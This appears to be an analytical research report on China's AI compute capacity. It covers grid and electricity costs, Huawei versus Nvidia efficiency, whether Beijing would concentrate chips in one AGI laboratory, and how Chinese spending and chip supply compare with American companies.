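China's planning agency expects the country to invest more than 5 trillion yuan (about $750 billion) in the grid between 2026 and 2030, according to Global Times' *China has 42 intelligent computing clusters with 10,000-card scale* (2026). This presumably includes the main grid operator's 4 trillion yuan plan. The money will pay for long-distance lines and links between provinces, but also for city and rural networks that do little for AI.

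The national energy plan for the same years includes AI's electricity demand for the first time and calls for closer coordination of electricity and computing, according to DIGITIMES's *China makes AI power a national priority in new five-year energy plan* (2026). In the zones that follow this approach, planners choose sites for data centres and power plants together. A developer might build a wind farm, batteries and a data centre as one project, connect them directly and use the public grid as backup. Világgazdaság reports that these connections let some projects avoid part of the transmission charges and some of the national grid's limits.

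am730's *首份AI及能源發展年度報告 全國算力用電量年均增逾千億度* (2026) reports that new data centres at the national computing hubs should get 80% of their electricity from green sources. A large training run continues day and night, so it needs another source of power when the wind drops. According to the IEA, its demand can also change by more than half of the equipment's rated power within a second. Batteries can absorb these swings, but during longer periods of low wind the project will probably depend on coal plants elsewhere on the grid.

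China also builds data centres faster, typically in 12 to 18 months versus 18 to 24 in the United States. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction costs around Ulanqab are about 20% lower than in China's larger cities.

### How much more power do Huawei's systems use?

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C accelerators across 16 racks, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared the two systems in April 2025, using their rated speeds and its own estimates of total power.

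| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 300,000 trillion | 180,000 trillion |
| H100-equivalents | about 300 | about 180 |
| Power | about 560 kilowatts | about 145 kilowatts |
| Power per H100-equivalent | about 1,840 watts | about 800 watts |

Huawei's system is faster overall than Nvidia's but uses 2.3 times as much electricity per unit of rated computation. It uses about a quarter more than even an installed H100, a chip from 2022. The real difference is probably larger, because Nvidia's better software lets developers use more of its chips' rated speed.

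The gap may also grow. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia claims its new Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt, though chipmakers tend to choose tasks that suit their products. Huawei says stacking processor layers reduced power use by 41% in its latest phone chip, but stacked Ascend chips are still years away.

### The bill for a million H100-equivalents

Suppose a laboratory runs a million H100-equivalents at full power all year, and cooling and other equipment add 20% to the chips' electricity use. The table compares Ulanqab's tariff with the American industrial average of about 9 cents per kWh.

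| | Huawei CloudMatrix | Nvidia GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the computing equipment | 1.84 GW | 0.80 GW |
| Power including cooling | 2.2 GW | 0.96 GW |
| Electricity per year | 19.4 billion kWh | 8.4 billion kWh |
| Yearly bill in Ulanqab | 6.9 billion yuan ($1.04 billion) | 3.0 billion yuan ($450 million) |
| Yearly bill at the US tariff | 11.7 billion yuan ($1.75 billion) | 5.0 billion yuan ($750 million) |

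A Chinese laboratory with Huawei systems in Ulanqab would pay about $290 million a year more for electricity than an American laboratory with Nvidia systems in the United States. Cheap Chinese electricity offsets about 70% of the extra cost of running the less efficient chips. The two bills would be equal if the Chinese tariff fell to 3.9 cents (0.26 yuan) per kilowatt-hour.

Local discounts might bring the Huawei laboratory's electricity bill below its American competitor's. El Español reports that western computing hubs offer data centres with domestic chips subsidised tariffs below 0.4 yuan, and Világgazdaság adds that such centres can get cheaper water and lower taxes. Some data centres may already pay much less than the standard Ulanqab tariff. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc bùng nổ năng lượng nhằm san lấp khoảng cách AI*, which relays Nikkei Asia, gives a price of about 3 cents. At that price,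 the Huawei laboratory would pay $580 million a year, less than its American competitor.

Cutting this laboratory's electricity price from 5.3 to 3 cents would cost about $450 million a year, which local governments or state-owned power companies would probably have to cover. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies finds Chinese electricity prices comparable to American ones, according to El Español, so a laboratory's price advantage depends on where it builds and which subsidies it gets.

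### Is energy China's decisive advantage?

Elon Musk said in January 2026 that AI companies would soon produce more chips than they could switch on, except in China. OpenAI has warned the US government that an "electron gap" threatens American leadership. Musk's company and OpenAI both need electricity for their own data centres, so they have an interest in faster approval for new power plants. But long waits for grid connections show that the problem is real.

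El Español makes a better argument, that a country with plenty of power can make do with inefficient chips. A CloudMatrix fleet with the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would need about 3.9 GW including cooling, roughly a quarter of the capacity planned around Ulanqab. It would use about 34 billion kWh a year. Chinese consumption should grow by about 600 billion kWh a year until 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's annual power consumption increase to reach around 600 bln kWh* (2026), so the fleet would take less than 6% of one year's growth. David Fishman, an analyst at the consultancy Lantau Group, doesn't expect a lack of electricity to hold back any data-centre expansion in China.

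Electricity is also a small part of the cost of a Chinese AI fleet. At the two prices available for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, chips equivalent to a million H100s would cost between $40 billion and $75 billion. If the older chips in the CloudMatrix cost the same per unit of computing power, five years of electricity in Ulanqab would add between 7% and 13% to the cost of the chips.

Abundant electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips. Huawei's expected output for 2026 would need only about 2 GW, even at the CloudMatrix's poor efficiency. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026) estimates that Huawei chips made since 2025 will use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity at the end of 2026. Another power plant would therefore add almost nothing to China's computing power, although the paper argues that energy will settle the contest. Cheap electricity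 can help a little by making it worthwhile to keep older chips running for longer.

American companies have also built much more total data-centre capacity so far, despite their weaker grid. SemiAnalysis estimates that the United States has about 56 GW and China about 24 GW.

### When would power decide the matter?

Electricity would decide the contest if shortages stalled American projects while Chinese chip output grew quickly. American projects could plausibly stall. American data centres could be short 44 GW in 2028, according to VietTimes, and Heffernan cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of about 49 GW. At the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200 system, 44 GW could run about 46 million H100-equivalents, twice Nvidia's expected production in 2026.

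American companies have some ways around a power shortage. Replacing H100s with Blackwell chips gives them about 1.8 times as much computing from the same electricity, and they can build in countries with spare power. They are also planning gas-fired plants beside their data centres. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of these by 2030, mostly in the United States, but warns that turbines are scarce and that developers need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than their data centres use.

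Chinese chip output is the harder part of the condition to meet. Even if the five American hyperscalers could add nothing to the 14 million H100-equivalents they owned at the end of 2025, Huawei would need about 14 years to make that many at the rate Epoch expects for 2028 with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. At the 2030 rate in Epoch's optimistic scenario, it would need about a year. An American power shortage would therefore have to last into the 2030s to change the outcome, unless China found another large source of chips.

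If Chinese output did grow that fast, electricity would become a constraint in China too. Running an extra 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents each year at the CloudMatrix's efficiency would add 230 to 350 billion kWh to annual demand every year, or 40% to 60% of the expected growth in China's electricity consumption. Newer chips should need less power, but planners could no longer treat AI as a small addition to demand.

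## Would Beijing concentrate its resources on one AGI effort?

Chips are China's scarcest input, and many companies, universities and public bodies now share them. Beijing could give a large part to one laboratory, but its leaders would have to want AGI enough to take chips from other users. Specialists on Chinese policy disagree about whether they want it that much.

### Is AGI a goal of the Chinese state?

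The fullest case that AGI is central to Beijing's plans comes from *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, a 2025 analysis by the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. It traces this goal from the government's 2017 AI plan, through speeches by Xi Jinping and local AGI programmes, to the national "AI Plus" policy of August 2025. It argues that Beijing sees no conflict between research on general AI and the spread of AI through the economy, because wide use brings in money and public support, and breakthroughs free China from dependence on foreign technology.

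Kyle Chan (2026) disagrees in *Does China care about AGI?* He thinks Chinese policymakers treat AI like electricity or the internet, as a tool that improves many industries over a long period. He also finds little sense in China that the first country to reach AGI will win everything. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, has said that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical path once someone else has shown that it works. In April 2026, Chan testified to Congress for the hearing *China’s Campaign to Steal America’s AI Edge* that achieving AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

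Both sides sometimes infer what officials think from remarks by company staff, though official texts are better evidence. The Jamestown analysis cites Alibaba's Eddie Wu, who called AGI a certainty, and Chan cites Yao.

The State Council's 2017 plan includes research on "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". Jamestown treats this as a core target, while Chan points out that the phrase appears only once, in passing. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either human-like general intelligence or AI that handles many kinds of task, so a single mention in a long plan is weak evidence of a national AGI goal.

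A Politburo meeting in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, is better evidence for the Jamestown side, though the Jamestown analysis doesn't mention it. At the meeting, the Communist Party's top leaders called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. Chan argues that they used the term to mean general AI as opposed to specialised AI, and quotes an explanatory article in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper. But the passage he quotes also equates general AI with "strong AI", which can draw inferences as people do and solve unfamiliar problems creatively. American developers mean something close to this by AGI. The leaders were therefore probably interested in AGI, although they announced no deadline, budget or organisation for it.

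The AI Plus policy supports Chan's view. It doesn't refer directly to AGI, and its best-known targets are for adoption. The State Council wants use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Jamestown describes the policy's milestones as linked to AGI, but China could meet both adoption targets with models no more capable than today's.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, appeared a month after Chan's essay and contains a little more about AGI. Contributors to DigiChina's forum on the plan found 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. The plan encourages "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI" and proposes exploring very large computing clusters. The government's 2026 work report does not mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth researching but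 not urgent enough for a one-year plan.

Together, the texts show that Beijing wants research on general AI but gives higher priority to using AI throughout the economy. Chan is right about the order of priorities but understates official interest in AGI.

### What have officials said since September 2026?

After Xi and President Trump met in September, the White House said they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This does not show that Beijing has adopted superintelligence as a goal. Trump's officials use the term for AI of every kind, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) explains, and Chinese officials have continued to talk about AI.

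The US and Chinese governments have mostly discussed AI safety. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that they would warn each other of serious incidents and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Wang Yi called for the two countries to develop and govern AI together and keep it under human control. These statements are little evidence for or against a possible AGI programme, because a government planning one would also have good reason to make them.

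Domestic announcements are more useful, and one from early December describes a broad research programme with no single project at its centre. According to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*, industry ministry officials at a press conference on AI Plus promised support for advanced chips, basic algorithms and brain-inspired AI. They also reported that over 30% of large industrial companies now use AI in manufacturing.

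In October the government centralised one input, data, by founding China National Data Group, a state-owned company that will combine data from different industries and regions. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called this a strategic decision by the top leadership, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. The company is backed by state telecom operators and power companies, and will sell and share data across the economy (The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*). A state AGI laboratory could use this data, but the company has no control over anyone's chips.

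### How does the whole-nation system work?

If Beijing decided to build AGI, it would probably use what it calls the "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), which organises many institutions around a technology that the government considers vital. The new system uses companies and markets as well as the state orders that the old one relied on.

The Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body created in 2023 and headed by Ding, makes the top decisions. The money comes from the central budget, state funds and banks, local governments and companies. National laboratories, universities and companies do the work. Officials can assign a task to one of them or publish a problem and let teams compete to solve it.

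Xi praised this ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings when he visited a technology park near Beijing in February 2026, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Greek site Enikos. But the park itself spreads resources widely. It houses hundreds of companies, and the city government gives companies there free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars.

The usual precedent is the "two bombs, one satellite" programme. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched its first satellite in 1970. A committee under Premier Zhou Enlai could give orders to ministries, factories, provinces and the army. The Soviet Union had withdrawn its experts in 1960, and in 1961, during a famine, China's leaders debated whether to stop the weapons work and decided to continue. The state also chose where scientists worked. The physicist Wang Ganchang,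 for example, disappeared from public life for 17 years and worked under a false name.

Today's closest equivalent is China's drive for a self-sufficient chip industry, which Chan described to Congress as "Manhattan Project-like". Huawei coordinates a group of foundries and toolmakers, and the Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures", particularly for chips.

| | Nuclear weapons, 1960s | Chipmaking, 2020s | A possible AGI effort |
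|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Zhou Enlai's committee | The Party's science commission | Probably the same commission |
| Who pays | Central government | State funds, banks, local governments and companies | Probably the same mix |
| Who does the work | State factories and institutes | Huawei, SMIC, toolmakers and state institutes | Mostly private laboratories and cloud companies |
| Test of success | A nuclear explosion | Working chips at a tolerable yield | None agreed |

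The comparison with the bomb fails mainly because the state owned the factories and employed the scientists in the 1960s, while most of China's best AI researchers now work for rival companies, which also own or rent many of the best chips. The bomb-makers also had no paying customers to serve, and they knew that a bomb was possible because other countries had built one. An AGI effort would have to choose a research path without knowing that AGI is possible.

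Policy has also been moving away from the old model. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University notes in the DigiChina forum that the new Five-Year Plan promises leading companies "greater autonomy" over technical methods, partners and spending in state-funded projects. Officials could reverse this policy for AGI, but they have only just adopted it.

### What would pooling require?

Officials would first have to bring enough chips under one manager. Three large internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s in 2026, enough to fill about 3,750 servers in total. To combine them, workers would have to switch the servers off, move them to one site and connect them with a new network, which could take weeks or months. The transfer would also breach the companies' American licences.

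The state could lease whole data centres and leave the machines where they are. But a single large training run would then have to work across several sites, which would slow it down. Assigning new chips before delivery would be easier. Officials could send a large share of Huawei's training chips to one site, but Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which have also placed orders, would have to wait.

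The laboratory's engineers would then have to adapt their software. Most Chinese developers have written their training programs for Nvidia's CUDA tools. To use Ascend chips, they have to rewrite the small routines that carry out each calculation, replace the software through which chips exchange data, and check that a model still learns as before. An error in one routine may show up only after days of training. DeepSeek is now moving its software from CUDA to Huawei's CANN tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The more developers switch for their own reasons, the easier it will be to combine their chips later.

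Choosing the laboratory may be the hardest decision. DeepSeek has a state shareholder, experience with Ascend chips and a founder who wants AGI. Alibaba has its own chips and a large cloud business. Beijing could also choose one of its own institutions, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory or Peng Cheng Laboratory, both profiled in MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with city and ministry support, has AGI as its stated goal, but it favours brain-inspired methods, while the leading companies build large language models.

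Any ranking of these candidates would soon be out of date. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index of model intelligence in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Officials choosing a champion would probably have picked DeepSeek in early 2025 and might have picked Moonshot in July 2026.

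Finally, the chosen laboratory would take computing power from paying customers. Cloud companies would lose revenue and might have to refund customers who had paid in advance. A large AGI effort would also compete with Beijing's main AI policy, AI Plus, under which the state tells factories and hospitals to adopt AI tools that need computing power to run.

### Is one large effort better than several?

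The argument for pooling is strongest when chips are scarce. Suppose five laboratories each train a model on 20,000 accelerators for 100 days, using 2 million chip-days per run. One laboratory with all 100,000 accelerators would have 10 million chip-days, or the equivalent of 8 million if the larger cluster were 20% less efficient. Even then, its model would get four times as much training compute as any of the five. Pooling would also keep laboratories from repeating one another's experiments.

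Pressure to pool resources may grow if Chinese laboratories fall further behind. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap between Chinese and American models could widen from 3–6 months to about 9 months.

Chinese developers already get some of the benefits of pooling without doing it, because they publish many of their methods and models and their rivals don't have to rediscover everything. Chan's testimony gives an example involving attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier words matter for the next one. DeepSeek found a way to do this with less computation, and others, including Z.ai (Zhipu), adopted it. Moonshot developed a different solution to the same problem. A single laboratory could have tested both, but its managers might have dropped one early to save chips.

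Competition also shows which teams are good. More companies are still joining in, and The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three large entrants from other parts of the technology industry. If Beijing denied chips to all but one developer, it could no longer compare them and might not notice for a year that the one it backed had chosen a bad design. Some researchers at the losing companies would join the backed developer, while others would leave for different work or go abroad if they could.

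Provincial governments would resist as well. Shanghai has its own AGI research programme, Anhui has a three-year plan for general AI, and Chongqing has a general AI institute. *China, long seen as the world's factory, is now building AI* (Deng, 2026) reports that the city of Beijing planned to add 50,000 petaflops of AI computing power in the second half of 2026. That equals about 50,000 H100s if the figure uses dense 16-bit ratings. The central government can overrule these governments, but their officials have jobs, tax income and promotions to lose, and they control land and permits.

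If China relied on a single laboratory, a fire, a serious software fault or a corruption case like those at the Big Fund could stop the whole programme. Foreign spies and sanctions officials would also know which laboratory to target. With several strong laboratories, China can lose one and continue the work.

Partly concentrating resources makes more sense for Beijing than a complete merger. Beijing could give one or two laboratories first claim on new Ascend chips and one very large cluster, while leaving the rest of the industry alone. The favoured laboratories could train larger models, and the others would still be there if the favoured ones failed. Beijing would probably need a shock to go further, such as clear evidence that an American laboratory was close to AGI or that the United States had gained a major military advantage from AI.

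### How could outsiders tell that pooling had begun?

If Beijing were racing to AGI, Chan would expect it to let in as many H200s as possible, take control of private data centres and discourage companies from releasing their best models openly. None of these had happened by December 2026. Beijing was still keeping most H200s out, and its national platforms could schedule only a small part of the country's computing power. State media were celebrating the open release of Kimi K3. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) called the model one member of a "China team".

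Chan's chip test is less reliable than it looks, because a government that wanted AGI within ten years might still refuse American chips to support its own chipmakers if it expected Washington to cut off supplies again. His other two tests have fewer problems, although companies may also close their models to earn more from them. Other signs would come from customers, suppliers and staff.

| Possible sign | Situation in late 2026 | Innocent explanation |
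|---|---|---|
| Beijing admits the stored H200s and most go to one laboratory | About 600,000 reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | Relief for companies short of chips |
| The Zhengzhou cluster turns away outside users for months | Sugon promises wide access | Repairs or upgrades |
| Huawei delays other customers' Ascends while one site fills up | No known case | Production problems |
| Leading developers stop releasing models and papers | Open releases continue | A search for revenue |
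| Senior researchers from several rivals join one employer | No known mass move | Ordinary recruitment |
| Provinces close or merge their AGI programmes | Beijing city is still expanding its computing power | Budget cuts |

Any one of these could have an ordinary cause, but two or three within a few months would be hard to explain without a central decision. Delays for Huawei's other customers would be the most informative, because Alibaba and Tencent would probably have to explain the missing capacity to their investors.

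A small programme could escape notice. The secret Shenzhen laboratory finished its EUV prototype months before reporters revealed it, and a few hundred researchers with 20,000 chips would be easier to hide than a national cluster. Chan doubts that such a programme exists, partly because Beijing lets officials and company founders discuss AGI openly. This openness is evidence against a general policy of secrecy, but it doesn't rule out one hidden laboratory. A programme large enough to take chips from the whole industry would leave far more traces.

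## How does the plausible scale compare with a US effort?

Private companies account for most US spending on AI, so their investment is the main comparison for a Chinese state programme. The US government doesn't direct that spending, just as the Chinese government doesn't direct the budgets of Alibaba and Tencent.

### What American companies spend

After their first-quarter results, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026. By October the total was $720 billion to $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald expects them to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027. SpaceX plans to spend another $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion on data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900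 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times.

This spending could fall without any government decision. Google, Meta and Amazon had combined free cash flow of -$45 billion in the third quarter, down from $36 billion a year earlier. The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their results. But they can't stop spending quickly, since Google alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases from suppliers.

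An American government programme would need its own budget or a claim on the companies' machines. US GDP is a little over $30 trillion, so 0.5% of it would be more than $150 billion a year, compared with $109 billion for the same share of China's GDP. Congress would have to approve the money. In its first year or two, the programme would mostly take chips from other American buyers, because the memory that accelerators need is scarce worldwide. The US government did something similar during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put its own orders for medical goods ahead of private ones.

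### Comparing the money

China's planning agency expects 4 trillion yuan of investment in computing networks over five years, or about $119 billion a year. The four American companies are spending roughly six times that annual amount in 2026.

| Yearly spending | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | 720 to 740 |
| Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, at their recent pace | 108 to 153 |
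| Expected investment in Chinese computing networks | 119 |
| An extra 0.5% of China's GDP | 109 |
| China's draft data-centre plan | 59 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute, 2026 | about 50 |

The Chinese rows overlap, so they can't be added up, and the state controls only part of the money.

The last two rows are close. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. One American company is therefore spending nearly as much in a year as the draft plan would spend on a national network. The comparison slightly understates the Chinese plan, because OpenAI mostly rents its compute, while the plan would buy machines that last for several years.

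Comparing spending also makes China look stronger than it is, because a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300 buys three to six times as much computing power as a dollar on Huawei's Ascend 950DT.

### Comparing the chips

At the end of 2025, the five American hyperscalers owned about 14 million H100-equivalents, or 71% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. The five leading American laboratories together used about 6.1 million, mostly rented from the hyperscalers or owned by the laboratories' parent companies.

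Estimates for China depend on which chips are counted. Using Epoch's figure of about a million chips for Chinese companies, the hyperscalers lead by fourteen to one. The lead falls to five to one with ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million, which includes smuggled and rented chips. But some machines are counted on both sides of that second ratio, since ByteDance's largest known foreign cluster is a joint project with Oracle. The 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the overall American lead at roughly sixteen to one.

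The gap in new chips is wider. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, while all Chinese designers together will probably make about 1.1 million. Nvidia sells worldwide, but if American companies buy 70% of its output, close to the hyperscalers' share of existing compute, they will get about 16 million, or fifteen times China's output. Google's and Amazon's own chips would add to that.

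On these assumptions, American companies will have bought about 30 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. China will have about 2.9 million on its own territory, made up of the 1.8 million it had a year earlier and 2026 output. An American programme that used a tenth of American compute would roughly match a Chinese programme that used all the compute in China. Some of the newest chips on both sides will not yet be installed.

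### What would the three sizes cost?

Huawei's chip prices have risen quickly. In September Reuters reported that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000) for a 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months before. The 950PR, the version with slower memory, had risen from about 60,000 to over 80,000 yuan since January, and the older 910C from about 90,000 to over 110,000. Reuters' sources blamed the cost of memory, which Chinese chipmakers often buy on the grey market for several times the normal price.

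Huawei's forecast of $12 billion in AI chip revenue understates what its 2026 output would cost, because it covers only orders received by the end of April, most of them for the cheap 950PR, according to Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026). Multiplying Epoch's estimate of each model's output by its September price gives a better figure:

- 750,000 of the 950PR at 80,000 yuan cost 60 billion yuan.
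- 430,000 of the 910C at 110,000 yuan cost 47 billion yuan.
- 320,000 of the 950DT at 250,000 yuan cost 80 billion yuan.

The total is 187 billion yuan ($28 billion), or about 213,000 yuan ($32,000) per H100-equivalent.

A complete site also needs servers, networks and buildings. Fitzgerald reports that Google put about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter into servers and networking equipment and 35% into data centres. Assuming accelerators make up three-quarters of the spending on servers and networking, a complete site costs about twice as much as its accelerators. For Huawei's 2026 mix of chips, that is about 430,000 yuan per H100-equivalent, close to the 480,000 yuan implied by China's national investment and capacity targets.

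The table uses 950DTs for the single cluster and Huawei's 2026 mix for the larger sizes. Electricity use at every size is assumed to match that of CloudMatrix systems and to be billed at Ulanqab's electricity tariff.

| | 100,000 Ascend 950DTs | OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | Five US hyperscalers, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 50,000 | 1.74 million | 14 million |
| Cost of chips | 25 billion yuan ($3.7 billion) | 370 billion yuan ($55 billion) | 3 trillion yuan ($450 billion) |
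| Cost of complete sites | 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) | 740 billion yuan ($110 billion) | 6 trillion yuan ($900 billion) |
| Power, including cooling | 0.1 GW | 3.9 GW | 31 GW |
| Electricity per year | 0.35 billion yuan ($50 million) | 12 billion yuan ($1.8 billion) | 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) |
| Share of Huawei's output | A third of the 950DTs made in 2026 | Two years of all chips | 16 years of all chips |

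The central government could easily pay for the cluster. The chips would cost 3% of the 800 billion yuan that the 2026 special bonds raised for national strategies and security, and the complete site would cost about 6%. But 100,000 Ascends have half the rated speed of 100,000 H100s. Matching the H100s would take 200,000 Ascends and about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion). The government could still afford that, but the cluster would use almost two-thirds of the 950DTs that Huawei makes in 2026.

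Beijing could pay for an OpenAI-sized fleet by borrowing about an extra 0.5% of GDP for one year. Huawei would need two years to make the chips, even if it supplied no other customers. Leaving out the chips for public users wouldn't shorten the wait much. A research-only laboratory would still need about 900,000 H100-equivalents, and Huawei's 2026 output includes only about 490,000 in chips suited to training.

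By then OpenAI would be far ahead. If its fleet grows as fast as its compute budget, the company will have about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

Matching the hyperscalers would cost China about 4% of one year's GDP. It could spread the payments over several years, though this would severely set back its other plans. At Huawei's present rate of production, China would have to wait until the 2040s for the chips.

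### Which assumption matters most?

A programme that received a quarter of the AI compute China makes in a year would get 275,000 of 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is a large share for one laboratory. By comparison, OpenAI used about 11% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were running worldwide at the end of 2025.

The programme's budget is 727 billion yuan ($109 billion), the amount raised in the first year by borrowing an extra 0.5% of GDP. Its sites would cost only about 117 billion yuan ($17 billion), so it would have far more money than it could spend on Chinese chips. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

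| Assumption | Less favourable | More favourable | H100-equivalents gained in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of chips | Double | Half | 275,000 in both cases |
| Yield of processors | Half | Double | About 275,000 in both cases |
| Foreign memory for Huawei's chips | None | Twice as much as in 2026 | 180,000 to 370,000 |
| Finished chips smuggled in | None | As many as in 2025 | 275,000 to 395,000 |
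| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | Beijing keeps them out | Beijing admits all 600,000 | 275,000 to 425,000 |
| Share of compute pooled | 10% | 50% | 110,000 to 550,000 |

The share of China's AI chips that the programme pools affects the result most, followed by the supply of foreign memory and finished American chips. Chip prices don't affect it, because even if the programme took every AI chip made in China and each cost twice as much, the sites would cost about 700 billion yuan, just within the budget.

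The yield row assumes that memory remains the limit. If yields halved, SMIC would need twice as many wafers to make the same number of Ascends, and Huawei could maintain its output only if Beijing took the extra wafers from phones or other customers.

A government determined enough to pool half of the country's new compute would probably also let in the H200s. If the programme took half of both, it would gain 850,000 H100-equivalents in its first year, three times the starting figure. Taking the H200s would, however, breach the buyers' American licences.

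The programme could also take over existing machines. If it took a quarter of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025 and a quarter of the chip output of 2026 and 2027, it would have about a million by the end of 2027, assuming output stays at the 2026 level. Half of each would give it about 2 million, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Many of the existing chips are H20s or older models that suit inference better than training, so either fleet would be less useful to researchers than its total suggests.

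After about 2028, factory output could matter more than pooling. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. A quarter of that would be at least 3 million, more than China could get in 2026 by pooling everything.

### Do lower costs and better methods close the gap?

Blablová and Rahman calculated that in 2022 Huawei's Ascend 910B gave the same computing power per dollar as Nvidia's H100, with about a third of the speed at about a third of the price. Nvidia now leads on computing power per dollar as well as speed. Construction is still cheaper in China, and so is electricity in some places. These savings would matter a lot to a company with a fixed budget, but they don't help a state programme that is limited by chip supply rather than money.

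More efficient training is a better objection, because it gets more out of the same chips. Halving the computation needed for a model helps a laboratory as much as doubling its hardware. Harithas expects China to look for algorithms that make its chip shortage less important. But American laboratories can use published methods too, so an efficient method helps China reach a given level of ability sooner but narrows the gap only if rivals can't or won't copy it.

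Diminishing returns help China more reliably. Each improvement in a model takes several times as much compute as the one before, so a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute won't build models that are ten times worse. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a laboratory with a tenth of OpenAI's compute has as much as OpenAI had about 20 months earlier.

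Chinese models are much closer to American ones than that. 80,000 Hours reports that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. If compute grows fourfold a year, that lag corresponds to having about half as much compute. The best Chinese laboratories may have more than a tenth of their American rivals' compute, but they are almost certainly also getting more out of each unit of it.

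China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at about 3%, the smallest on record. This is consistent with a six-month lag. If the best American model scores 90 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 87, the gap is about 3%, but American models may have passed 87 six months earlier. Scores also bunch together when a test becomes too easy. The lag in months is a better guide to whether China is catching up.

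Copying explains much of the short lag between Chinese and American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says that Chinese laboratories can use methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, buy the same training exercises for less, and train their models on American models' answers, which is called distillation. The article estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages, about twice the present lag.

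tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make a similar distinction. They separate what China achieves with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States, including smuggled chips and distillation. They want to know whether China would catch up if American companies slowed down. The distinction matters just as much for a state-directed AGI effort, because Beijing could rely only on the Chinese part if relations got worse.

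In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and Chinese resources for useful capabilities. China's 2030 computing target and its power surplus are easy to misread in these ways. American investment plans deserve the same caution, since the spending that companies plan for 2027 has not yet produced any trained models.

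### Would the lag survive the loss of rented chips?

ChinaTalk's count suggests that Chinese companies rented about 1.03 million of their 2.8 million H100-equivalents abroad. Losing all the rented compute would cut their total by 37%. With frontier compute growing fourfold a year, that loss would set them back about four months, lengthening the lag from six and a half months to between ten and eleven. Tom's Hardware gives a slightly lower figure of up to nine months.

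The calculation is crude because estimates of rented compute vary widely and the US government may grant some licences. It also treats all chips alike, even though some of the best chips Chinese developers have for training are rented.

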